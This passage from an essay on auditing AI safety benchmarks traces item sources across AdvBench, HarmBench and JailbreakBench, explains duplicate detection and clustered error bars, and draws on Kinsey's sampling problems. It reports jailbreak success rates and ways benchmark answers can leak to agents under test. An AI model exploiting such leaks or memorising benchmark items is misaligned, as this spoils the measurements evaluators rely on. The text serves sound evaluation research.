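Later work concentrated on agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, mentions early evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between safety scores and capability depends on the scoring method. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in stored records, the headline score correlated at 0.76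 with a general knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16.

Three benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not completing harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records. These two abilities seemed to conflict when Wang and colleagues tested only seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was close to zero with 18 models. Ren's correlations, from 26 models, might also change with a different selection of models.

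Wang and colleagues also calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The petty-deceit benchmark has a similar flaw, since a model that refused every request, even innocent ones, would have a failure rate of 0%. An auditor should calculate the score of a program that always gives the same response before accepting any claim that one model is safer than another.

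| Claim | Checks on the items | Checks on the test and the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model can fail in this way | The text alone shows that the model should refuse; testers may lawfully keep the item | A person has confirmed that the answer is harmful; others can run the item again |
| It fails at this rate on these items | The list is complete and the labels are correct | The testers state the grader, the number of answers per item and what they counted |
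| It fails at this rate in real use | The items come from a known population of requests, and the auditor knows how the creators selected them | The model has the same settings and safeguards as in the product |
| Model A is safer than model B | Neither model has trained on the items, and nobody built them to defeat one of the two | Both models face the same items, grader and number of tries; there are enough items to detect the difference; the testers report what a model that always refuses would score |
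| The model is safe enough to release | The items cover every serious kind of harm and meet the conditions for each claim in the argument | Someone has stated the acceptable risk; evidence supports every step from the test to the release, including evidence from outside benchmarks where failures are rare |

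## Tracing items to their sources and counting the independent ones

Once auditors know which claim the score has to support, they can trace where the items came from and record the results in a source table with one row per item. The table shows how good the evidence for each origin is and how many separate sources the benchmark has, which is often far fewer than its number of items.

### Building the source table

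Most documentation describes a dataset as a whole. For the SafetyPrompts review, Röttger and colleagues recorded 23 pieces of information about each dataset, from how it was made to where it was published. This is a good starting list, but it doesn't show which items in a mixed set were written by hand and which were copied. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also has a field for each of its 100 items that names the dataset it came from.

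A full row contains the item's text (or a code number, if the text has to stay locked away), its label, the date, and the person, account or model that produced it. It states whether they wrote the item from scratch, filled in a template, or copied or reworded something older. It also gives the earliest known source, the date the item first became public, and a number that it shares with its duplicates. The last column grades the evidence:

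- **Original record seen:** the auditor has read a dated draft, a submission log or the original chat.
- **Contributor identified:** the auditor knows who produced the item and could question them, but has seen no record.
- **Second-hand statement:** a paper, supplier or colleague describes the origin. For anyone outside the Kinsey Institute, the origin of Kinsey's tables 31 to 34 still has this grade.
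- **Unknown:** nobody has given an account of the origin, or the accounts contradict each other.

Part of the table for the petty-deceit benchmark might look like this:

| Item | Contributor | How made | Earliest known source | Public since | Duplicate group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note about mouldy cake | Writer A | By hand | A's dated draft | Not public | 1 | Original record seen |
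| Note about stale biscuits | Writer A | Reworded from the cake item | A's dated draft | Not public | 1 | Original record seen |
| Excuse for missing choir practice | Writer B | By hand | B, who kept no draft | 2025 | 2 | Contributor identified |
| Council letter about wind chimes | "Real user" | Copied from a chat, according to the supplier | The supplier's declaration | Not public | 3 | Second-hand statement |
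| Glowing review of one's own jam stall | Blank | Blank | An older benchmark that gives no source | 2023 | 4 | Unknown |

The blanks in the last row should stay blank, because an item with no recorded source may not be original. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) coded missing evidence as "unknown" and never as a sign that all was well. Two of them also made the same 117 judgements separately before comparing notes, and agreed on 90. Since careful people disagreed that often, it makes sense to have a second person fill in at least some of the rows.

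Tracing 10,000 items by hand is impractical, so an auditor can draw a random sample from each supplier or older dataset. If all 60 items sampled from one supplier have the origin it declared, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of that supplier's items have a different origin.

### Searching for duplicates

Looking for duplicates first saves work, since two copies of an item need tracing only once. The search begins with exact matches. *REACT* (2026), a study of how to control models' reasoning, first removed differences in character encoding, spacing and capital letters that could hide a copy. It then found that two sets of its training material shared 88 prompts.

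This misses items in which someone has changed a word. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, compared 200 test queries by cutting each into overlapping strings of eight characters. For every pair, it divided the number of strings that occurred in both queries by the number that occurred in either. Two queries with 30 strings in common and 50 altogether would score 0.6. At a threshold of 0.8, 38 queries were redundant. All of them came from one collection of questions about laboratory protocols, where the largest group had twelve near-copies.

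The number of near-duplicates an auditor finds depends a good deal on the threshold. For *TSHA*, a benchmark on hazards in the home, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 12,971 images from 60 videos. Almost none were exact copies, but the share of neighbouring images that counted as near-duplicates rose from 8% to 33% as the threshold became looser. A result reported at only one threshold therefore partly reflects the auditor's choice of threshold.

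Comparing strings also fails when two items ask for the same thing in different words. "Write a note telling my flatmate the cake has gone mouldy" and "How do I keep the last slice without admitting I want it?" share almost no words. A language model can suggest such pairs, but a person has to read them and decide whether they ask for the same thing.

Duplicates can be useful. Testers may reword a request ten times to see whether the answer changes. The auditor can keep such items, give them the same group number, and calculate the failure rate twice, once over all items and once with each group counted as a single item. Jin and colleagues did this and wrote that duplicates do not shift their averages "in expectation", but in their results the share of queries that Claude Opus 4.5 did not comply with rose from 23% to 28% when each group counted once. Those percentages correspond to 46 queries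 out of 200 and the same 46 out of 162, so the model presumably complied with every duplicated query.

### From AdvBench to JailbreakBench

Tracing the 1,130 items in AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench shows that the three benchmarks are closely related, so a model that does well on all of them has not necessarily passed three separate tests.

AdvBench, from 2023, is the oldest of the three. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a language model wrote its 520 prompts and that 24 of them ask for the same thing. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, classed over 45% of AdvBench's prompts as near-identical to another at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, and 16% of HarmBench's as duplicates at a looser 0.85. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner described many AdvBench prompts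 as only superficially different, and another complained that most sentences in BeaverTails reworked the same harmful action.

*HarmBench*, published in 2024, reports that several of its authors wrote the items by hand, guided by a summary, made with GPT-4, of four AI companies' usage rules. They modelled 200 of the 510 items on AdvBench and on the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition. "Modelled on" could mean anything from borrowing a topic to changing two words. Chao and colleagues write that HarmBench "assimilated" the competition's items, which sounds more like copying. An auditor would have to compare the texts to see how close they are. AdvBench and HarmBench also share authors, including Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, so anything they overlooked in 2023 may be missing from both.

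JailbreakBench has 100 items: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from the competition or HarmBench, and 55 new ones. Each item has a source field, so readers can compare results by source. One method of getting round refusals worked on Vicuna, an older open model, for 58% of the new items, 83% of those from AdvBench and 81% of those from the competition or HarmBench. The overall rate was 69%, eleven points higher than the rate for the new items alone. Chao and colleagues think such gaps probably reflect a different mix of topics. They may be right, but the people who design attacks may also have practised on the older items, and the 18 AdvBench items are too few to settle the question.

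The source field for the 18 AdvBench items leads back to a language model. Unless AdvBench's creators kept the instructions they gave the model, an auditor can trace the items no further than a second-hand statement.

Other benchmarks have drawn on the same sources. Souly and colleagues took about a tenth of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts from AdvBench and describe 70% as their own. *REACT* used StrongREJECT as a test but counted only 273 of the prompts as independent of its training sources, and it reported results on prompts from related sources separately. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the SafetyPrompts review, ten consist entirely of items from older datasets.

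Merging benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combined 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, then removed 27 that appeared in more than one, leaving 1,946. StrongREJECT alone took about 31 prompts from AdvBench, so the search may have missed edited copies. The near-duplicates within AdvBench presumably stayed in as well.

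*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* points out that people who reuse a dataset also adopt its definition of harm. If three related benchmarks all label a request harmful, the auditor may have only one independent judgment, which two of the teams inherited. A wrong label can spread the same way.

### What documentation can add

Auditors could skip much of this tracing if creators recorded their sources while building the dataset. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the creators answer standard questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. An auditor can fill in several columns of the source table from a good datasheet. But creators write their own datasheets, and they usually describe the dataset as a whole. If a datasheet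 lists the sources of the prompts as "crowdworkers and existing datasets", the auditor still doesn't know which prompt came from which source.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, checks this kind of information from outside. It traces the datasets used to train language models back to their original publishers. In its first large audit, in 2023, the group found that websites hosting datasets often left out the licence or listed the wrong one.

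A copied benchmark item may still be subject to the licence of its source dataset. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 15 had no specified licence and another 15 prohibited commercial use. A company that tests its product on items copied from a dataset that prohibits commercial use may be unknowingly breaching the licence.

### Tracing items forwards

Auditors also need to know where an item has been used since publication, because the model under test may have trained on it. Developers sometimes disclose this. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) trained models to refuse 250 prompts from AdvBench and compared those prompts with HarmBench's before testing. It found no copies but did find related intents, so it does not claim that the two sets are fully independent. That caution was wise, given how HarmBench was made. HarmBench's creators forbid developers to tune their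 defences on its 410 test items or on anything with the same meaning. A company can follow this rule and still train on AdvBench, which would prepare its model well for the test. Chao and colleagues publish attack prompts and suggest that developers could train models on them.

Developers usually don't disclose what a model was trained on, so auditors have to rely on indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues faced this problem with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on tasks such as programming and web browsing. They examined nine combinations of a benchmark and the software that runs it, and classified three routes by which answers could reach the agent as open, partly open, closed or unknown. The tasks and solutions may have been available for training, the agent may be able to look them up during the test, or the testing software may pass on the answers.

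None of the 27 assessments rated a route as closed. But the audit confirmed leaks in only four of the nine cases, all through the testing software and one of them in an earlier version. An open route shows only that a leak was possible, so it matters which of these two findings a report quotes. Yang and colleagues also ran 40 web searches for 20 programming tasks on one day in August 2026. In 35 of them, a page linked to the task appeared among the first ten results, and seven led directly to the solution. An agent with a browser could have found those solutions, but the searches don't show that any agent did.

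To see whether familiarity affected the scores, they compared benchmark tasks with similar tasks from the same software projects. Given three guesses at which file a programmer had changed to fix a bug, GPT-4.1 was right in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The gap could reflect familiarity, but it could easily be chance, since its 95% interval ran from −3 to +23 points.

An auditor could run the same comparison on a harmful-content benchmark by writing new items that match the old ones in topic, length and seriousness, keeping them secret, and seeing whether the model fails more often on them. The auditor could also check what the testing software sends to the model. If it sent the label "deception" along with the request for the cake note, the model would have a strong hint about how to answer.

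The "public since" column helps to rule out some cases, since a model can't have learned an item from a web page that appeared after its training ended. But anyone who tests a model on a company's servers has to send the items to that company, so even unpublished items may have reached it during an earlier test.

### Counting sources instead of items

Once the table is filled in, the auditor can count the sources. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a model fails 10% of them. The usual 95% margin of error, which treats the items as 500 independent observations, is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 2.6 percentage points. But if ten people wrote 50 items each, one may have written mostly about flatmates and another may have phrased everything very politely. The model may then fail far more of one writer's items than another's.

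Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one street, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per source, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are within a source. It is 0 if one item's result doesn't help predict the others from that source, and 1 if they all pass or fail together. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent random observations that would give the same precision.

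If ρ is 0.2, the design effect for the ten writers is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. Their 500 items are therefore equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error is 8.6 percentage points instead of 2.6. The failure rate on items of this kind could be from about 1% to 19%.

The next table gives the effective sample size of 500 items for other numbers of contributors and other values of ρ:

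| Contributors | Items from each | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 145 | 46 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 345 | 179 | 91 |
| 250 | 2 | 476 | 417 | 333 |

Asking the same people for more items hardly helps, because the effective sample size always stays below the number of sources divided by ρ. With a ρ of 0.2, items from ten contributors are equivalent to at most 50 independent items, even if the contributors write 50,000. At the same ρ, the nearly 13,000 images from the 60 home videos are equivalent to fewer than 300 independent images.

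A claim about these 500 items alone needs no such correction.

### Estimating ρ

An auditor can estimate ρ by comparing the contributors' failure rates. Suppose the ten writers each wrote 50 items, which produced 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 and 21 failures respectively, for an overall failure rate of 10%. If the items were independent, the writers' failure rates would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points by chance. The observed standard deviation is nearly 14 points, which corresponds to a ρ of just under 0.2.

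The auditor has to recalculate ρ for every model and every grader, because it depends on the results and not on the wording of the items. A model that refuses every item has a ρ of zero on any benchmark, because its results don't differ from item to item.

What counts as a source is partly a matter of judgement. AILuminate's English prompts, for example, came from three suppliers. The auditor should count suppliers if each supplier's instructions shaped what its staff wrote, or individual writers if personal habits mattered more. Grouping by supplier is more cautious because it also accounts for any similarity between prompts by the same writer. But three groups are too few to estimate ρ well, so the auditor may need to report results for both groupings.

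### When a few people supply most of the items

The simple formula assumes that every source contributes equally, which volunteers seldom do. When contributions are unequal, the auditor squares each source's number of items, adds the squares and divides by the total number of items to get m. Suppose one person wrote 320 of the 500 items and nine others wrote 20 each. Then m is 212 and, with ρ still at 0.2, the 500 items are equivalent to only about 12 independent ones.

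Jin and colleagues seem to have overlooked this. They calculated that their 200 queries were equivalent to 162 independent ones, and that intervals treating all 200 as independent were too narrow by a factor of 1.11. This is correct if each group of near-copies counts as one query. But in the plain average over all 200, a group of twelve has twelve times the weight of a single query. If the members of each group always passed or failed together, the 200 queries would be equivalent to only about 82 independent ones, and the factor would be 1.56.

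Large collections from the public need this check most. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming dataset contains 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers from language models. Souly and colleagues point out that nobody had filtered it for repetition. In a hypothetical case where 300 workers contributed equally and ρ was 0.2, the conversations would be worth about 1,500 independent ones. If 30 of the 300 had supplied half of the total, the figure would fall to about 530. A reader who sees only the total can't tell these cases apart, so creators should publish the number of items per contributor.

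Public contests such as HackAPrompt have the same difficulty. In addition, their organisers can count submissions per account, but the number of accounts is only a rough guide to the number of independent sources, because one player may have several accounts and a team may share one.

### Error bars in practice

An auditor who has the contributors' results doesn't need to calculate ρ. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller proposed using clustered standard errors when testing language models, as other fields have done for decades. The method directly measures how far each group's total differs from what the average would predict.

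At the average failure rate, each of the ten writers would have five failures. Subtracting five from each writer's actual count, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 414. The square root of 414, divided by the 500 items, gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 1.3, so clustering makes the standard error about three times as large. The example is invented, but Anthropic, which published Miller's advice, reports ratios of over three on popular tests.

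The audit of agent leaderboards shows the effect on real data. Its 100 pairs of tasks came from only ten software projects. When Yang and colleagues accounted for this shared origin, the interval for GPT-4.1's ten-point gap widened from between −3 and +23 to between −13 and +33.

Clustered standard errors can be too small when there are few groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formulas usually underestimate uncertainty badly on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For clustered errors, the number of groups matters more than the number of items, so a benchmark of 5,000 items from ten people is still small. A common remedy for ten groups is to multiply the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96, which raises the margin for the ten writers from 8.0 to 9.2 points.

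Testers have been slow to adopt Miller's proposal. The software library *evalci* (2026) was meant to make adoption easier, on the view that the statistics had long existed and testers lacked only a convenient tool. The groupings it handles include repeated answers to the same item. To group items by contributor, testers also need a record of who contributed each one, which software can't recover if nobody kept it.

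Even published error bars can be hard to interpret. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post on the blog statsforevals, quotes Anthropic's label on recent results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The label doesn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals. "Within problems" also suggests that the bars reflect how much a model's answers to the same problem vary, but not how much the score depends on which problems were chosen for the test.

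### One source, or one shared error

None of these methods works on data from a single source, such as Kinsey's tables on children. Estimating ρ requires comparing the differences between sources with the differences within them, and 500 items by one person give only one failure rate. Other people's items might have produced a rate of 2% or 40%, and we couldn't tell from the data. If ρ were 0.2, the 500 items would be equivalent to about 5 independent ones, and if it were 0.02, to about 46.

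Having ten sources doesn't help if they all share the same error. The formulas assume that errors differ from one source to the next and partly cancel out. Suppose a supplier told ten writers to pass off invented requests as real ones, and all ten got their requests from the same chatbot. The failure rates on the ten sets of items might be very similar. The estimate of ρ would then be close to zero, the effective sample size close to 500, and the margin of error only 2.6 points, though the items would be no evidence of what real users ask. The auditor's best chance of noticing is the evidence column, which would list only the supplier's word for all 500 items.

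## Judging whom and what the sample represents

Ten honest writers who have never met can still give a false picture of what people ask chatbots if all ten are lawyers. The source table won't show this problem, because the sources are independent. Kinsey's interviews with adults raise the same problem. Unlike the tables on children, they came from thousands of people who spoke for themselves, and critics mainly questioned whether those people were like everyone else.

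In the encyclopedia article *Errors*, Mosteller and Elashoff distinguish the target population, which researchers want to describe, from the sampled population, which they draw their sample from. A psychologist may want laws of learning that hold for all organisms but test only second-year students at one college. Kinsey's target was Americans in general.

### How Kinsey found his interviewees

Kinsey began by interviewing students in his own classes. Later he and his colleagues visited all 48 states, although Indiana and its neighbours supplied more people than any other region. He listed as many kinds of social group as he could and approached them for interviews. The 1948 book draws on about 5,300 men, and its 1953 sequel on about 6,000 women.

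Kinsey realised that the people most eager to talk about sex might also have had the most of it. He therefore tried to interview every member of some groups, which he called "100 percent groups". Washington Monthly mentions sororities, garden clubs and church congregations. He first won over the leader, whose example brought in the first volunteers. Members who were willing but hadn't wanted to be seen volunteering came next, and those who gave in to pressure from the rest came last. These groups supplied about a quarter of his data.

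His sample still differed from the US population. Just under half of the men had white-collar jobs, a far larger share than nationally, and too many had been to college. The Los Angeles Times (2004) adds that Kinsey interviewed too few devout people and too many prisoners.

The number of prisoners in Kinsey's sample is hard to establish. Washington Monthly calls prisoners and the patrons of gay bars a small fraction of the sample. Psychology Wiki puts present and former inmates at 25% of the sample and male prostitutes at another 5%. It is a weak source, but if its figures are roughly right, Washington Monthly's "small fraction" is wrong.

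### The statisticians' review

In 1950 the American Statistical Association appointed William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey to assess the methods of the 1948 book. Their paper, *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report* (1953), examined the interviews, sampling, analysis and conclusions. The association published the full review, with its appendices, in 1954.

Brecher and Brecher (1986), in *Extracting Valid Sexological Findings from Severely Flawed and Biased Population Samples*, quote the central criticism of Kinsey's sampling. He had not drawn people at random, so his findings were "subject to systematic errors of unknown magnitude due to selective sampling". This means that nobody could tell how far off the figures might be, not that they were wrong.

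MacTutor's *Reviews of William Gemmell Cochran's books* reproduces two notices of the review from 1955. In one, Paul Hanly Furfey mentions possible errors of memory, weak statistical analysis and overly precise conclusions from a limited sample. The statisticians also thought Kinsey should have marked the statements he could not document, which would have helped readers of the children's tables.

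The other notice, by Quinn McNemar, reports the credit they gave Kinsey. In an appendix, the psychologist W. O. Jenkins compared Kinsey's work with the eight most important other studies of sex and judged it superior, though far from perfect. Anscombe (2003), in *Quiet Contributor*, also writes that the book balanced praise with constructive suggestions, but Anscombe was Tukey's nephew. Doing better than eight earlier studies was an achievement, though it doesn't make Kinsey's percentages accurate.

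Tukey's best-known comment on Kinsey is much harsher. According to his 2000 New York Times obituary, *John Tukey, 85, Statistician; Coined the Word 'Software'*, he said that three people selected at random would have been better than 300 chosen by Kinsey. The obituary gives no source for this, and another version has three to five people in the random sample, so the story may have been embellished in retelling.

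### Do volunteers differ from other people?

Volunteer bias arises when people who choose to take part in a study differ from those who do not. Before the 1948 book came out, the psychologist Abraham Maslow looked for this bias by comparing students who volunteered for a Kinsey interview with students who didn't. The volunteers scored higher on a test of self-esteem. In his earlier research, people with high self-esteem had reported less conventional sex lives, so Maslow concluded that Kinsey's volunteers did not represent the population. His evidence was indirect, though, because he compared the groups' self-esteem, not their sexual behaviour.

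*Sources of Sampling Bias in Sex Studies* reports a more direct test, using data on 1,000 engaged, college-educated couples. Some couples volunteered for an interview like Kinsey's, while others refused to discuss sex until they were married. Researchers later obtained the sexual information from all 666 couples they followed up after marriage, including 159 who had refused earlier. Only one of seven differences between volunteers and refusers was statistically significant, and there is roughly a 30% chance of at least one such result even if the groups are identical. Because Kinsey had recruited through clubs, the study also examined membership of organisations, and none of those 11 comparisons was significant.

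This supports Kinsey's defenders only weakly. Only 159 couples had refused, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of five percentage points. All the couples had agreed to fill in a questionnaire about their engagement, so the study also had no information on people who refuse to take part in any research.

Kinsey compared his whole sample with his 100 percent groups, and Brecher and Brecher report that the results were substantially the same. This counts in his favour, because every member of those groups took part. But somebody still had to let him into each group, and the groups that admitted a sex researcher may not be typical of their kind.

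In the 1970s Morton Hunt tried to avoid volunteer bias by not mentioning his survey when he recruited people. He picked them at random from telephone directories and invited them to discuss trends in American sexual behaviour. Nearly everyone who came filled in his questionnaire, but they were still volunteers, because they had agreed to talk about sex with strangers.

### Why removing the prisoners was not enough

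In 1979, Gebhard and Alan Johnson responded to the complaint about prisoners by publishing new tables that left out prisoners and other groups they considered sexually biased. According to the bookseller Blackwell's, this left 5,637 males and 5,609 females. If they started from all 18,000 interviews, they excluded more than a third.

To Gebhard's surprise, the results hardly changed. The share of men with at least one homosexual experience fell from 37% to 36.4%. Kinsey had also reported that 10% of men were more or less exclusively homosexual for at least three years. Without prisoners, the figure was 9.9% for white men who had been to college and 12.7% for those with less education.

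So the prisoners had not inflated the 37%. But the remaining men had also volunteered to talk to Kinsey, and removing the prisoners doesn't correct for the bias of relying on volunteers.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 sing in the shower. A researcher asks everyone for an interview about singing. Half of the singers and a quarter of the others agree, which gives 100 singers and 200 non-singers. The researcher concludes that 33% of the town sings in the shower, but the true figure is 20%. A critic then notices that 60 of the 300 belong to the drama society and demands their removal. If 20 of those 60 sing, the researcher is left with 80 singers among 240 people, which is still 33%. The drama society did not skew the result. The estimate is too high because singers were more likely to agree to an interview.

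### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave a formula for this kind of error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018):

error = ρσ√((N − n)/n)

The error is the sample's average minus the population's. N is the number of people in the population and n the number in the sample. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which for a yes/no question is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share of people who would answer yes. ρ (rho) is the correlation, over the whole population, between taking part and the answer. (This is a different ρ from the one in the design effect.)

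In the town, N is 1,000, n is 300 and σ is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. The correlation between singing and taking part, ρ, is 0.22. Multiplying 0.22 by 0.4 and by √(700/300) gives 0.13, which is the gap between 20% and 33%. The formula is exact, but it requires ρ, which normally nobody knows without information on the people who stayed away.

A random sample makes ρ zero apart from chance, so its typical error is σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would typically be as far off:

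equivalent random sample = n / ((N − n)ρ²)

For Kinsey's men, n is 5,300 and N is roughly 50 million, the number of American men at the time. If ρ was 0.005, the sample was as informative as 5,300 / (49,994,700 × 0.000025), or about four, randomly selected people, so Tukey's remark would not have been absurd, whether or not he made it.

Even a correlation of 0.005 matters here. Only about one man in 9,400 took part, so even a large difference in willingness produces a tiny correlation. For the 37% figure, a ρ of 0.005 would mean that men with homosexual experience were about 2.6 times as likely as other men to end up in the sample. The next table shows the effect of smaller differences. All of these values are hypothetical because nobody measured the real one.

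| How many times as likely to take part | ρ | True share if the sample shows 37% | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0005 | 35% | about 470 |
| 1.5 | 0.002 | 28% | about 26 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 23% | about 9 |
| 2.6 | 0.005 | 18% | about 4 |

More interviews would not have made Kinsey's 37% figure more accurate. If the same kinds of men had remained equally eager to be interviewed, his planned 100,000 histories would have produced the same figure, with a much smaller and more misleading margin of error.

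### What random samples found

In 1992 a team led by Edward Laumann at the University of Chicago interviewed a random sample of 3,432 Americans aged 18 to 59. Nine per cent of the men reported sexual activity with another man since puberty. The Kinsey Institute lists these results alongside those of other surveys.

Volunteer bias alone could turn 9% into 37% only if men with such experience were about six times as likely as other men to talk to Kinsey. That seems a lot, and other things may have contributed. The surveys were more than forty years apart, and men may have been less frank with Laumann's interviewers. A difference in definitions can't explain the gap, since Kinsey counted only contact to orgasm, a narrower definition than Laumann's.

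Estimates from random samples also vary. Using national surveys from 1970 and 1988, Fay and colleagues estimated that at least 20.3% of men had had a homosexual experience to orgasm. In national data from 2006 to 2008, about 4% to 6% of men had ever had any same-sex contact. The true figure for 1948 was probably well below 37%, but we can't determine it from these surveys.

Kinsey maintained that random sampling could not work for a study of sex because too many people would refuse. His biographer, Jonathan Gathorne-Hardy, adds that small groups could almost disappear from a random sample. They had a point, since a random sample in which many people refuse is partly a sample of volunteers. But researchers who use random sampling know how many people are missing. If they select 1,000 people and 800 answer, and 72 of those say yes, the true share among the 1,000 must lie between 7.2% and 27.2%,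 provided the answers are honest. Kinsey could not work out such limits because he had no list of the people who might have taken part.

Some of Kinsey's figures look better than others. Laumann told Washington Monthly that Kinsey's estimate of exclusively homosexual men, 4%, was close to the real figure of about 3%. But he thought the figures for premarital sex were too high, partly because Kinsey had interviewed so many students, who married late. Meng's formula would lead us to expect this, because ρ is specific to each question. An auditor who has shown that a sample is sound for one question therefore has to check it separately for every other question.

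### Which requests does a benchmark stand for?

Meng's formula also applies to benchmarks. The population is a set of requests, "taking part" means being in the benchmark, and the "answer" is whether the model fails. If requests that make the model fail are more likely to be included, the measured failure rate will be too high, however many items the benchmark has.

Benchmark creators test every item they have, so they may not think of the items as a sample. Mosteller and Elashoff warn researchers who believe they have studied a whole population to consider which population they hope their results apply to.

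The auditor can start by describing the target population in one sentence, such as "requests for help with petty deceit that adults in Britain sent to this chatbot in the first half of 2026". A second sentence should describe the population the creators drew from, which for the benchmark with the cake note might be "lies that three colleagues thought of in an afternoon". Often the second sentence is enough to show that the failure rate can't describe real use.

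If the two descriptions are closer, the auditor needs real requests for comparison, and company studies are the obvious source. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic. Most conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing. The cake note would presumably have counted as writing, along with many innocent messages to flatmates. A benchmark of only requests for lies therefore can't show how well a model tells the dishonest note from ordinary ones.

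That study also excluded some users, including those who had opted out of having their chats used for training and those whose accounts had been banned or deactivated. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of ordinary use. But banned users are more likely than most to have made harmful requests, so such a sample may contain too few of those requests for a harmful-content benchmark.

Public collections can have the opposite problem. *WildChat* (2024) collected conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, so its users were volunteers, like Kinsey's interviewees. Such a service might attract people with embarrassing requests they would rather not make from an account in their own name, and it would probably deter people with confidential work documents. Neither a company's logs nor a public collection is a neutral standard, so it makes sense to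 compare a benchmark with both.

For a simple comparison, the auditor mixes 100 benchmark items with 100 real requests of the same kind and asks two people who haven't seen either set to sort them. By guessing, they would get about half right. If both get nearly all of them right, they can usually say what gave the items away. The benchmark items might all be one sentence long, have no spelling mistakes and never refer to anything earlier in the conversation. The auditor then has to find out whether these differences affect how often the model fails.

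Suppose the model fails on 4% of one-line requests and 20% of longer ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 12%. If nine in ten real requests are one line long, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%, or 5.6%. Pollsters adjust their samples the same way when they have interviewed too many graduates. But weighting by length corrects only for length, much as Gebhard's new tables dealt only with the groups he removed. If the benchmark's creators also preferred unusually clever requests, both the 4% and the 20% may be too high.

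### Items chosen because a model failed on them

Benchmark creators often test many candidate items and keep the ones that models fail. This saves money, because an item that every model handles well doesn't help to tell models apart. But because the items are selected for failure, the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of how often models fail in general.

Suppose a company has 1,000 real requests. The model always fails on 20 of them, fails one time in ten on another 400, and never fails on the remaining 580. In a first run it fails on the 20 and on about 40 of the 400, about 60 failures in total, or 6%. The company keeps these 60 or so requests as its new benchmark and discards the rest.

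When the company runs the same model on the new benchmark, the model fails again on the 20 and on about 4 of the 40. The benchmark's failure rate is 40%, more than six times the true rate of 6%. The model also seems to have improved greatly since the first run, in which it failed on all 60 by definition. Nobody has changed it, but many of the 40 original failures were due to chance. If the company had released a slightly different version between the two runs, it could honestly believe that it had fixed more than half of the failures.

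The remedy is to run the old model again on the finished set and compare the new model with that second result. This removes the effect of luck for the old model, though the set may still contain the old model's particular weaknesses. To recover the overall failure rate, the company also has to keep the 940 requests it rejected. On a second run the old model would fail on about 36 of those and 24 of the requests in the benchmark, which makes 60 in 1,000 again. Testing a random sample of the rejects would give an estimate with far fewer tests. The auditor should therefore ask how many candidates there were, which model the creators used to choose among them, and whether the rejects still exist.

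*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests ordinary competence, not harmful content. It has 544 questions that people find easy, which the team deliberately built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

Those models therefore made mistakes on 2% to 4% of the questions. Their error rate on easy questions in general is probably lower, because the team started from known failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but this figure also depends on which failures went into the exam, so the share among the mistakes users meet may differ.

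None of this is a fault in the exam. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst, which can be found by testing where models have failed before. When they required models to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for the top five dropped to 86%. This result is a useful warning against assuming that a model that gets an easy question right once will always do so.

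### When to choose items deliberately

Deliberate selection is right when the aim is to find failures, since a tester who knows of a weak spot should start there. It is also right for checking repairs. If a model used to write the council letter about wind chimes, the company should test that request again after every update.

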